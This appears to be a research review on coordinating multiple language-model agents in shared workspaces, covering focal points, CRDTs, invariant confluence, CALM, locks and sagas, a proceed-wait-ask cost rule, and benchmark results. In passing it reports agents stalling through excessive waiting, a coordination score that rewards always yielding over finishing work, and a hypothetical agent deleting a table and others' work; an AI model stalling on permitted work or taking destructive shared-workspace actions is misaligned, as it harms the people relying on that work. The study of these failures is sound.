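Language models share some focal points, but not reliably. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models coordination questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in earlier research. The models did about as well as the Amsterdam group but clearly worse than the Nottingham group. Longer reasoning didn't help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled, which can't coordinate agents that see different orders. A rule such as "the first agent listed goes first" therefore needs a list that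 all the agents see in the same order.

### Partners trained separately

Agents from different developers may each have a good way to break ties and still fail when they work together. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting separately built agents to cooperate the first time they meet. Many agents learn by self-play, practicing with copies of themselves, and each training run can produce different arbitrary habits. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that learn to avoid each other by swerving. In some runs they learn to swerve left and in others right, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

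*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners, but only 2.52 with partners from other training runs.

Their remedy, other-play, trains an agent with a partner whose labels are shuffled in ways that leave the game itself unchanged. In Hanabi, for instance, the partner might see red cards as blue. If J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies and φ is a random relabeling, training maximizes the average of

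J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all such relabelings. Any habit that depends on an arbitrary label now scores badly.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with ten levers. Two strangers score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two strangers match only one time in nine and average 0.11. Other-play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that both players can identify without labels. In Hanabi, other-play raised the score with unfamiliar partners from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when combined with an extra training task. It also seems robust to differences in programming. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested other-play agents from 11 versions of the training code in another game. The agents scored 4.85 when paired across versions and 4.89 when paired within a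 version.

But other-play can't choose between equivalent options. If the two agents in the go-or-wait game are interchangeable, it leads to the random rule worth 0.10 rather than the priority rule worth 1. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* that agents could overcome this when each could see what the other was paying attention to, which amounts to restoring a coordination signal. Treutlein and colleagues proved that a shared tie-breaking function also works, but they considered it unsatisfactory for strangers, who can't agree on one in advance. This objection matters less in a shared workspace, because whoever runs it can usually set such a rule.

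When language models have no agreed convention, they tend to assume one that doesn't exist. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall and show Bob the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Since nobody has agreed on what the light means, removing the wall is the best choice, and it guarantees a total of 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro decided that "on" naturally meant cat, while GPT-5.2 decided that it naturally meant dog. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made things worse. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. When all the agents had a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, they consistently removed the wall. The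 same instruction made them too cautious in longer games, where they could have worked out a convention as they played.

Names alone don't break ties either. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, asked two copies of a model to collect eight balls within ten steps without exchanging messages. If both chose the same ball, neither got it. With the models' randomness turned off, the copies never finished, even when one was called Leader and the other Follower, because the labels didn't specify which ball each should take. Yuan and colleagues then had each agent work out how the task should be divided and take the share that matched its role. Across all their tasks, including some where the agents had to choose the same target, this succeeded 99.6% of the time. Agents that tried to predict each other's moves succeeded 71.1% of the time.

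## Theory: when going ahead is safe, and what each choice costs

Some actions are safe whatever the other agents are doing, so an agent can take them without any coordination signal. Database researchers have fairly exact tests for recognizing them. For other actions, the agent has to weigh the damage it might do by proceeding against the time it would lose by yielding or escalating.

### Operations that commute

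Two operations commute if they give the same result in either order. Suppose a shared counter of completed tests stands at 10. "Add 3" and "add 5" commute, because the result is 18 either way. "Add 3" and "double it" don't, because the result is 26 in one order and 23 in the other.

This helps only if the system applies the operations themselves. If agents A and B both read 10 and then save their own totals, 13 and 15, one of the additions disappears in a lost update. A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) prevents this by storing data in a form that separate copies can always merge. As Almeida (2023) explains in *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, copies that have received the same updates have equivalent states, even if the updates arrived in different orders. For the counter, each agent could keep its own running entry:

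| | A's entry | B's entry | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both copies at the start | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A's copy after A adds 3 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| B's copy after B adds 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Both copies after merging | 3 | 5 | 18 |

When two copies merge, each keeps the larger value for each entry, so a message that arrives late or twice does no harm.

*Designing a commutative replicated data type* (2007) proposed designing data so that its operations commute, and applied the idea to a text document that several people edit at once. The paper acknowledged that any real system also needs some data whose operations don't commute.

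Code is a hard case because identical copies can still be wrong. *CodeCRDT* (2025) tested the approach with coding agents in 600 trials. The copies matched character for character, but semantic conflicts still occurred. In the earlier example of the renamed function, a CRDT would apply both agents' edits to every copy, and every copy would contain the same broken program.

### Rules that survive a merge

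Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, started from what an application has to get right. An invariant is a rule that must always hold, such as "no two employees have the same ID number", and a state of the data is valid if it obeys the rule. Take any two valid states, Dᵢ and Dⱼ, that developed separately from the same earlier state, and write ⊔ for merging. A set of operations is invariant confluent if, for every such pair,

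Dᵢ ⊔ Dⱼ is also valid.

Bailis and colleagues proved that a system can keep every copy valid, always respond to requests and eventually bring its copies into agreement without coordination if and only if its operations are invariant confluent, meaning that merging valid copies always gives a valid result. Otherwise, two copies can each accept a change that is valid locally but makes the merged result invalid. A copy that receives no messages from the others can't detect such a conflict, and the proof of the CAP theorem uses the same argument.

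Giving a new employee *some* unused ID passes the test, because each server can draw from its own range of numbers. Giving them a *particular* ID fails, because one server might assign number 5 to Stan while another assigns it to Mary, leaving a duplicate in the merged list.

The two Claude Code instances that both created database migration 267 failed in this way. They could have avoided the clash by putting their own names in the file names, unless the project needed its migrations numbered in sequence, which does require coordination. Bailis and colleagues found the same problem in TPC-C, a standard benchmark that imitates a wholesale supplier's database. Ten of its twelve rules needed no coordination, but the two about sequential order numbers did. Their prototype gave each order a temporary ID and assigned the real number at the last moment. It spent less than 0.2% of its processing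 time on coordination and handled about 25 times as many orders as the best earlier system. Coding agents could similarly give migrations temporary names and number them at the merge.

The test applies to an operation and a rule together. Deleting an employee can't create a duplicate ID, but two deletions on separate copies can break a rule that at least one employee must remain. Operations can break a rule even if they commute, meaning that their order doesn't affect the result. If two servers each allow a $60 withdrawal from the same $100 account, every copy will eventually show a balance of −$20.

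A method called escrow avoids this problem by dividing the money in advance. Each of five servers might receive $20 of the $100, which it can pay out without consulting the others. Agents that share a computing budget could divide it the same way.

Invariant confluence protects only the rules that someone has written down. Databases declare many of their rules, but a code repository usually has many that nobody has recorded.

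### Conclusions that new information can't overturn

The CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", gives a related test for programs that draw conclusions from scattered information. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, call a program P monotonic if, for any sets of inputs S and T,

S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T).

According to the theorem, a program has a consistent, coordination-free implementation if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that more information can add to its output but never remove anything. "Consistent" here means that the outcome doesn't depend on the order or timing of messages.

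Machines can safely report a deadlock before they have received every message. If one machine knows that task A is waiting for task B, and another knows that B is waiting for A, the two can declare a deadlock as soon as they share this information. Further messages might reveal other deadlocks but can't rule out this one.

Garbage collection, which deletes objects that nothing refers to, fails the test. A machine might find no reference to an object, delete it, and then learn that another machine had a reference to it. To delete safely, the machine first has to confirm that it has heard from every other machine.

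The original proof covered only a restricted class of database programs. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the result to tasks with more than one acceptable outcome. According to the paper, a system needs coordination to make a commitment, which is an irrevocable decision that rules out an outcome that was still possible. Suppose three people are voting, and the first two votes are split. The system can safely announce that there is no majority *yet*. Announcing "no majority" as the final result means closing the polls before the third vote arrives, which rules out a majority. Similarly, an agent can report without coordination that it has found no calls to a function so far, but it needs coordination to report that there are none.

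Ju (2026), in *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, applied the theorem to 65 business workflows and classified 48 of them (74%) as monotonic. The other 17 all involved dividing a limited resource, such as a budget or staff. Ju then had three language models carry out ten tasks, with and without an agent that assigned the work and reconciled the results. Without that agent, the four allocation tasks failed every time, while success rates on the other six ranged from 60% to 100%. The allocation failures are not very surprising, because the uncoordinated agents saw only their own parts of the task and nobody reviewed the combined result. The 74% figure also depends on how one divides the work. When Ju reclassified ten workflows under different assumptions, three changed category.

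### Adding a file, renaming a function, deleting a table

Together, the two tests sort common actions in a workspace fairly well.

| Action | Rule at stake | Safe without coordination? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a new file | No two files have the same name | Yes, if the name is sure to be unique and nothing depends on the file being absent |
| Rename a shared function | Every call refers to a function that exists | No, because another agent may be adding a call to the old name |
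| Delete a database table | Nothing still needs the table | No, because another agent may have started using it |

Renaming a function means adding a new name and removing an old one, and only the removal is dangerous. An agent can add the new name immediately, keep the old one working, and wait to remove it until someone has confirmed that no unfinished work uses it.

Deleting a table resembles garbage collection because the agent must first conclude that nothing refers to the table. A more destructive deletion can pass the test for invariant confluence. Bailis and colleagues show that deleting a department can leave a new employee assigned to a department that no longer exists, but deleting the department and all its employees never leaves such a broken reference. Similarly, an agent that deleted a table and everything that used it would leave no broken references, but it would destroy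 others' work. The written rules therefore have to protect the work as well as the references.

A gentler approach is to record deletions without carrying them out. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe an Amazon shopping cart that keeps added items in one set and removed items in a second set that only grows. The cart contains whatever is in the first set but not the second, so the order of additions and removals doesn't affect the result. Checkout still requires coordination, because a change that arrives afterwards would be lost. A later design solved this by attaching a list of all the customer's earlier changes to the checkout request, so that each server could wait until it had them all. Agents could likewise mark a table as retired immediately and delete it only after every agent's work had been merged.

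### Locks, optimism and undoing

Actions that fail these tests need some form of control. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, argued that databases relied too heavily on locks. Locks create work even for programs that only read, they can cause deadlocks, and a program that may need to cancel its changes has to hold its locks until it finishes. They are also usually unnecessary, because the conflict they prevent wouldn't have happened. If two programs each repeatedly pick one of 1,000 objects at random, they need a lock only about once in 1,000 operations.

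Kung and Robinson instead proposed optimistic concurrency control, in which each program changes private copies and the system makes them public only if the check finds no stale reads. In the simplest version, no other program can write between the check and the moment the changes become public. They calculated that in a database index with 10,000 pages at its lowest level, one insertion would force another to restart less than 0.07% of the time.

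Locks can cause deadlocks, which a system breaks by making one program start again. Under optimistic control, a program may keep restarting and never finish, and Kung and Robinson solve this by locking the whole database for it. They wanted future systems to provide "just the right amount" of locking and optimism, depending on how likely conflicts were.

The argument for optimism depends on conflicts being rare and restarts being cheap. Language-model agents often violate both conditions, since they read widely and a restart can waste many minutes of inference. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) therefore recommends locks where wasted inference costs more than missed collaboration. Lyu and colleagues instead have the agent redo only the steps that relied on the changed information. (Measurements of what locks and restarts cost such agents come later.)

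Optimistic control also needs private copies, which are often unavailable on a live system. A command to a running server cluster takes effect immediately, so an agent can only undo it afterwards. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long database job, which they call a saga, into short steps so that others can do their own work between them. If the job can't finish, the system runs compensating actions to make up for the steps it has completed.

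Colombo and Pace describe an online bookshop in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*. The shop reduces its stock count, packs the books while charging the customer, and then books a courier. If no courier is available, it unpacks the books and refunds the customer, then corrects the stock count and sends an apology. Unlike a true reversal, these compensating actions leave traces, since the customer has seen a charge and a refund. If one of them fails, the system calls a person.

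An agent in a shared workspace may undo a step after other agents have built on it. Suppose agent A raises a setting from 10 to 20, and agent B then raises it to 30. If A undoes its step by restoring 10, B's change is lost too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work may therefore require coordination with the others.

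*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies an action as irreversible if no compensating action exists or if compensating would take too many resources. An agent can't unsend an email, for example, though it can always drop recent text from its own context.

### A rule for choosing

When coordination would help but is unavailable, an agent can compare expected costs. The following rule is a simple illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured how well it works. Let p be the chance of a conflict, R the cost of repairing one, W the cost of waiting and Q the cost of asking, all in minutes. The agent proceeds if

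p × R < W and p × R < Q.

Otherwise, it chooses the cheaper of waiting and asking.

Suppose proceeding carries a 20% chance of a conflict that would take 30 minutes to repair. The expected repair time is 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes. If waiting takes 10 minutes and asking takes 15, the agent should proceed.

Now suppose the conflict would destroy work worth 2,000 minutes. With a 20% chance of conflict, proceeding loses 400 minutes on average. Asking takes 15 minutes and waiting takes 10, so waiting is better only if it cuts the chance of a conflict below 0.25%, where the expected loss is 0.0025 × 2,000 = 5 minutes. If the agent will know no more after the wait than before, the chance is still 20% and waiting loses 10 + 400 = 410 minutes on average, so the agent should ask instead.

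A cheaper option is to read the relevant files again just before writing. Suppose this takes half a minute and cuts the chance of a conflict to 5%, because the agent notices most changes and adapts to them. (For simplicity, adapting takes no time.)

| Choice | Expected cost with a 30-minute repair | Expected cost with a 2,000-minute loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | 6 | 400 |
| Re-read, then proceed | 2 | 100.5 |
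| Wait, if this removes the risk | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, if the risk remains | 16 | 410 |
| Ask, if the answer settles the matter | 15 | 15 |

Re-reading is the best choice in the small-repair case but far from enough in the large-loss case. It can't reveal changes that another agent is still preparing, and someone else may write between the re-read and the agent's own write. Liu and colleagues' system closes that gap by checking for changes as part of the write, and it sends the file's current contents with any rejection.

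Unless an agent needs permission, asking is worthwhile only if the answer could change what it does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) defines the value of a question as the expected improvement in the agent's decisions minus the cost of asking.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyze the choice in more detail for agents that lack a piece of information. An agent can search for the answer, ask a person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. If p is the chance that the records contain the answer at all and α is the chance that one search finds it if it is there, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

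q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, for example, the chance of success falls from 30% on the first search to 21%, 14% and then 8%. At some point, asking becomes the better choice. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if a search succeeds. Waiting 15 minutes for a reply may therefore lose it much less than 15 minutes of work. But the person answering has limited time, and Wang and colleagues show that the best question to answer next depends on all the questions waiting.

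### Where the rule breaks down

An agent seldom knows the chance of a conflict, and Wang and colleagues leave the corresponding problem in their model to future work. But a rough guess is often enough. If a conflict would take 30 minutes to repair, proceeding is better than waiting whenever the chance of conflict is below 33%. If a conflict would lose 2,000 minutes, asking is better than proceeding whenever the chance is above 0.75%. The agent needs a more precise estimate only for cases between these two.

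A harder problem is that the chance of a conflict depends on what rule the other agents follow. Suppose there is a 40% chance that B wants to edit the same function as A, and A assumes that B would go ahead half the time. The chance of a conflict is then 20%, so A proceeds. But if B follows the same rule as A, it always goes ahead, which raises the chance to 40% and the expected repair to 12 minutes, so A should wait. If B reasons the same way, both wait and the chance of a conflict drops to zero, so by the same calculation both should have proceeded. This is the go-or-wait game again, and more careful calculation doesn't solve it. Whoever runs the workspace has to decide which agent goes first, for example with a priority rule, and should count everyone's repair time in R.

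Waiting may also never end. If there is a 10% chance that the other agent has crashed while holding a lock that never expires, the expected wait is infinite. A time limit keeps it finite. If asking takes 15 minutes, an agent that waits at most 10 minutes before asking spends at most 10 + 0.1 × 15 = 11.5 minutes on average.

Finally, some losses cannot be repaired, so the formula does not cover them. Averages are also a poor way to judge the risk of disaster, because small risks add up when agents take many actions. If each of 1,000 independent actions has a 0.1% chance of destroying something irreplaceable, the chance of at least one such loss is 63%.

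An agent can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible first, for instance by backing up a table before deleting it. If it can't, it should ask by default, even when the formula favors proceeding. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* requires explicit authorization for every action that the system can't compensate for. The agent also has to recognize which actions are irreversible. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) warns that when most steps become very easy to undo, agents and people start to treat the irreversible ones differently too.

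## Experiments: agents competing for the same resource

Several recent experiments have made language-model agents compete for the same resource at the same time. Some use a table game with forks, while others use shared programs or a live server cluster. Most compare agents that have no coordination signals with agents that have a rule, a lock or a way to exchange messages.

### Five philosophers and thirty steps

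*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) had language models play the dining philosophers game. Each table seats five copies of one model. At every step, a philosopher can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, put down any forks it holds, or wait. A philosopher holding both forks eats and then automatically puts them down. An episode lasts up to 30 steps.

In the simultaneous version, all five agents choose their moves without seeing the others' choices. In the sequential version, they move in a fixed order, and each sees the result of the previous move. By default, they can't send messages. The standard prompt includes a description of the problem and an instruction to avoid deadlock.

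| Player | Deadlocks, simultaneous (95% interval) | Meals per episode | Deadlocks, sequential (95% interval) | Meals per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 13.4 | 0% (0–16.1) | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 13.7 | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 13.1 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 8.1 | 0% (0–11.4) | 2.8 |
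| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 4.4 | 0% (0–11.4) | 1.7 |
| Random moves | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 9.1 | 0% (0–11.4) | 1.4 |

Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 episodes. GPT-5.2's interval overlaps the one for random moves, and most of the models' intervals overlap each other, so the table doesn't support a ranking. But it shows that a model can do much worse than chance.

Random players probably get stuck less often because they don't all reach for the fork on the same side and sometimes put a fork down for no reason. Copies of one model tend to reason alike, so all five may well grab the left fork on the first step.

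Avoiding deadlock doesn't guarantee that philosophers eat often. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 averaged 13 or 14 meals per simultaneous episode, while random players averaged 9. Hasan and BusiReddyGari record a deadlock as soon as every fork is held and nobody has two. A philosopher could still put a fork down at that point, so the deadlock rates measure how often agents enter a standoff, not whether they could get out of it.

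### Messages and rules

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed one thing at a time for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the simultaneous game. They chose it because it had the most room to improve.

| Change | Deadlocks (95% interval) | Meals per episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 4.4 |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 4.2 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% (0–16.1) | 16.7 |
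| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 16.0 |
| Ordering rule | 0% (0–16.1) | 22.0 |
| Random waiting | 0% (0–16.1) | 8.3 |
| Instruction to predict the neighbors' moves | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 17.6 |
| Ten philosophers in place of five | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) | 33.3 |

One round of messages made no detectable difference. With Llama 4 Maverick, the deadlock rate rose from 76.7% to 93.3%, although the confidence intervals overlap. A likely reason is that each philosopher announces a plan before reading anyone else's, and then all five have to adjust at once without comparing plans again. Three rounds gave them time to settle on different plans, and they then did what they had announced 76.2% of the time. The extra rounds took four to five times as many model calls.

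The ordering rule did better without extra calls. Even-numbered philosophers grab the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, so they can't all end up waiting in a circle. All 20 episodes ended with the same number of meals, which suggests that the model followed the rule exactly. But this rule had the lowest fairness score of any condition in the study.

The random-waiting prompt advised agents to let a turn or two pass now and then before grabbing. The agents had no random-number generator, so copies could have waited on the same turns. Their waits evidently varied enough to prevent deadlock in all 20 episodes, but the agents ate about as little as random players.

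It is less clear why the instruction to predict the neighbors' moves worked, because the same prompt also suggested waiting if everyone seemed likely to grab, and that suggestion alone might account for the result. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also found no detectable benefit from letting agents remember the last three or five steps.

The effect of group size probably doesn't carry over to shared code. In this game a deadlock has to involve the whole circle, so ten philosophers are less likely to deadlock than five. Two coding agents can deadlock over two files however many other agents share the workspace. The philosophers also have nothing else to do, while a coding agent that finds a file locked can work on something else or ask a person.

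### Failing by waiting

Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of sequential episodes, even though taking turns should make the game easy because each philosopher sees what the last one did. Hasan and BusiReddyGari trace this to excessive waiting. In its failed episodes, Claude waited on about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini in its successful ones. Claude's philosophers alternated between waiting and reaching for forks that weren't free, and none of them put a fork down before time ran out. The benchmark counts such timeouts as deadlocks, although they aren't the classic deadlock in which every philosopher holds one fork.

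The contrast with the other models is less sharp than it looks. The stated rule counts an episode as a deadlock if time runs out before every philosopher has eaten a target number of meals. The agents with a 0% rate averaged fewer than four meals per episode for the whole table, so at least one philosopher must often have eaten nothing. Those episodes should have counted as deadlocks, and it isn't clear why they didn't. Groups of Claude agents ate slightly more meals than groups of Gemini agents.

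Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, ran into a related problem in a June study with newer models. Philosophers moved one at a time in a shuffled order, had five turns each, and needed a separate turn to eat. Each episode received a score:

score = D + 0.5M − 0.3V − 0.1W

Here D is 1 if there was no deadlock and 0 otherwise, M is the number of meals divided by the number of turns, V is the variance in meals between philosophers, and W is the share of actions spent deliberately waiting.

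| Model, five philosophers | Score | Deadlocks | Meals per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.866 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.848 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.827 | 17% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.676 | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.454 | 53% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.128 | 87% | 0.5 |

Mistral-Small came third without eating a meal in 30 episodes. This was possible because avoiding deadlock adds 1 to the score while eating adds very little. A meal takes at least three turns (two to pick up forks and one to eat), so nobody can eat twice in five turns. M therefore can't exceed 0.2, and meals can add at most 0.1. If two of the five philosophers each eat once, the meals add 0.04 but the resulting inequality subtracts about 0.07. Five philosophers who waited on every turn would score 0.9, higher than any model in the table.

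An evaluation of coordination therefore needs to count finished work as well as collisions avoided, or agents that always yield will look like the best coordinators. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also trained Qwen3-14B on this score. The trained version ate less than the original and deadlocked slightly more often, but this was a single training run, so the difference may be noise.

The June study used different rules from the earlier one, so comparing the two can't show whether newer models coordinate better. GPT-5.2 had the lowest deadlock rate of any model in the simultaneous game, while GPT-5.4 had the highest of the four commercial models in June, but either the new rules or the new model could explain the difference. Newer versions of all the commercial models in both studies have since been released. The benefit of an ordering rule is more likely to last than any of the exact rates, because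 it follows from the structure of the game.

### Two correct agents and a wrong result

The philosophers know that they are competing for forks, but Lyu and colleagues studied agents that interfere with each other without knowing it. In their Kubernetes case, agent A repairs faulty services while agent B makes a trial copy (known as a canary) of a service called geo. The timings show how the interference happens.

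| Time | Event | What the agent now assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | A lists the services and finds three faulty ones, including geo | These three are all it has to repair |
| 4.5 seconds | B reads geo's software version, which is still the faulty one | This is the version to copy |
| 6.1 seconds | B creates the copy | The copy matches geo |
| 8.2 seconds | A repairs its three services | The repair is complete |

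The copy is left running the faulty version because the two agents' work overlapped. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version. In the opposite order, A would have found four faulty services and repaired them all.

The agents already wrote to different objects, as the instructions for Claude Code's agent teams require, but B's mistake came from what it had read. Lyu and colleagues argue that no stronger model would have acted differently. That seems too strong, since A noticed the new copy at the end and could have checked which version it was running.

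### Locks, retries and notices

Lyu and colleagues compared remedies on five office tasks and five cluster-repair tasks from existing benchmarks. For each task they wrote a second one that conflicted with it, and gave the two to separate agents running DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive model. They ran each pair ten times under each method. A trial passed if the final state matched what the agents would have produced working one after the other, in either order.

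| Method | Main problem | Speed compared with working in turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No coordination | Only 13% of trials pass | about 1.5× |
| Two-phase locking | 0.81 deadlocks per trial | 1.04× |
| Optimistic retry | 0.95 aborted attempts per trial | 0.93× |
| Notices | An agent misjudges a notice in 5% of trials | 1.4× |

Under two-phase locking, an agent locks whatever it reads or writes and keeps every lock until it finishes. Several agents can hold a read lock on the same object, but a write lock excludes all other agents. Agents read widely at the start, so two agents soon each hold a read lock on something the other needs to change, and neither can continue. The system then picks one agent, undoes its work and restarts it. With locking, passes rose sharply, but the agents lost almost all the time saved by working in parallel.

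Optimistic retry, which Kung and Robinson proposed for databases, was slower than having the agents take turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens. When a check found a conflict, the agent discarded all its work, including the parts that were still correct.

When one agent changes something that another has read, Lyu and colleagues' own method notifies the second agent of what changed. The second agent decides whether the change affects its plan and repairs only the steps that depended on the old information. This method used 1.15 times as many tokens as having the agents work in turn.

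The canary case shows the difference in time.

| Method | Time to finish | Copy ends on the right version? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | Yes |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | No |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 seconds | Yes |
| Optimistic retry | 63.7 seconds | Yes |
| Notices | 32.8 seconds | Yes |

With locks, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and B lost its first attempt and sat idle until A finished. With optimistic retry, B discarded about 32 seconds of work. With notices, B received notice that geo's version had changed, read it again and corrected one field of the copy. The correction was in place 6.4 seconds after A's change.

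Notices can cause a livelock if they go in both directions. Suppose x and y both start at 8. Agent A has to set x to half of y, and agent B has to set y to half of x. Each write makes the other agent's answer out of date, so both keep halving forever. Lyu and colleagues prevent this with another priority rule, which works because they rank the agents before the agents start. Notices then go only from higher-priority agents to lower-priority ones. If A ranks first, it sets x to 4 and is done. B is notified of the change, sets y to 2 and stops, as it would have if A had finished before B began.

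Before each write, the system also prepares a way to undo it, so that it can reorder writes that arrive in the wrong order. So an agent proceeds with reversible actions by default, but it has to wait until every agent ranked above it has finished before taking an action that can't be undone, such as a payment.

All of this requires tools that declare what they read and write, which ordinary shell commands don't do. In a separate test on 71 cluster tasks, a second agent built such tools as it needed them. It ended up with 25, including 12 that changed the cluster, and all 12 had a working undo.

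The 13% pass rate is a poor guide to ordinary work, because Lyu and colleagues wrote the second tasks to cause conflicts. Frequent conflicts also affect the comparison between methods, because they are the worst conditions for locks and retries. Agents that rarely touched the same resources would rarely have to restart. Each trial had only two agents, so the tests don't show how many notices a larger team would have to read.

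### Claiming parts of a program

Coding agents can also divide up the work on a program as they go. In *CodeCRDT*, one agent writes the outline of a small web application and marks the gaps. Up to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 then fill the gaps while watching a shared document, without sending each other messages. To claim a gap, an agent writes its name beside it, waits 50 milliseconds, and checks that the name is still there.

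That wait is probably too short. Updates took a median of 50 milliseconds to arrive, and 5% took 200 milliseconds or more. Two agents could each check before the other's claim arrived, then both start work on the same gap. The safety proof holds only if the copies have already converged, and an agent that has received no claim can't tell whether they have.

*CodeCRDT* compared parallel with sequential work on six small applications, running each 50 times per application. Parallel work was 21.1% faster for a game of tic-tac-toe, whose parts are mostly independent, and 39.4% slower for an algorithm visualizer, whose parts share their state. The parallel agents also wrote 189% more code for the visualizer. They took less time per character on five of the six applications, which the paper presents as evidence that coordination itself worked well. But agents that can't easily see what the others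 have built may write their own versions of it, so the extra code could be a result of poor coordination.

The 5–10% rate of semantic conflicts is a rough estimate from inspecting 60 of the 600 runs. The same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average to 10% or less. The experiment also had no comparison with locks.

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) tested explicit claims on files. Its agents work in one shared folder and have tools for claiming a file, posting a message and seeing who has claimed what. The system rejects a second claim on the same file, but an agent can still write to a file without claiming it. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had about ten minutes to build the server for a financial ledger. A language model graded the code from 0 to 1. Cho and Lee later started each finished server and checked ten basic functions, such as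 creating an account.

| Arrangement | Grade | Working functions out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 0.544 | 3.67 |
| Three phases in sequence, with a handover between them | 0.333 | 1.46 |
| Two agents in separate folders, with the later version of each file kept | 0.456 | 1.00 |
| Two agents in a shared folder | 0.575 | 4.91 |
| The same, with instructions on collaborating | 0.588 | 4.70 |
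| The same, with claims and messages as well | 0.669 | 5.06 |

Two agents that couldn't see each other's work did worse than one. Both wrote a file called server.ts, and when the experimenters combined the folders, one version silently replaced the other. This large-scale lost update left servers that started but had no other working functions.

Cho and Lee credit most of the improvement to explicit coordination. The grades fit that reading, but the number of working functions supports it less well. Sharing a folder brought almost the whole gain in working functions, and the instructions, claims and messages together added only 0.15 of a function. Even in the grades, the change from instructions to claims could be due to chance. The evidence that agents need to see one another's files is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they need to claim them.

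Pairs were also less likely to give up early, an advantage that has little to do with sharing. Across four tasks and three models, lone agents gave up after writing little more than a stub in 40 of 131 runs, compared with 5 of 94 runs for pairs with claims. On the ledger task, the average grade fell from 0.669 with two agents to 0.553 with three and 0.489 with four, while the number of messages grew quickly. Cho and Lee leave open whether the message traffic caused the decline.

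### Both agents back down

In one of Cho and Lee's logs, four agents were working on the ledger. Two of them, DEV-A and Developer-3, had claimed the same two files, and they behaved much like two people stepping aside for each other in a corridor.

1. At 45 seconds, DEV-A noticed the conflict and gave up types.ts and transactions.ts.
2. At 48 seconds, Developer-3 noticed it too and gave up the same files, so nobody had them.
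3. At 50 seconds, a third agent posted a message asking the two to coordinate.
4. At 60 seconds, Developer-3 claimed both files again.
5. At 350 seconds, Developer-3 still hadn't written transactions.ts, so the fourth agent wrote it to avoid holding up the others.

The project finished with 65 of its 66 tests passing. A rule such as "the earlier claim stands" would have resolved the conflict at once. Without one, the agents recovered because they could read each other's messages and one of them eventually ignored a claim that had produced no work.

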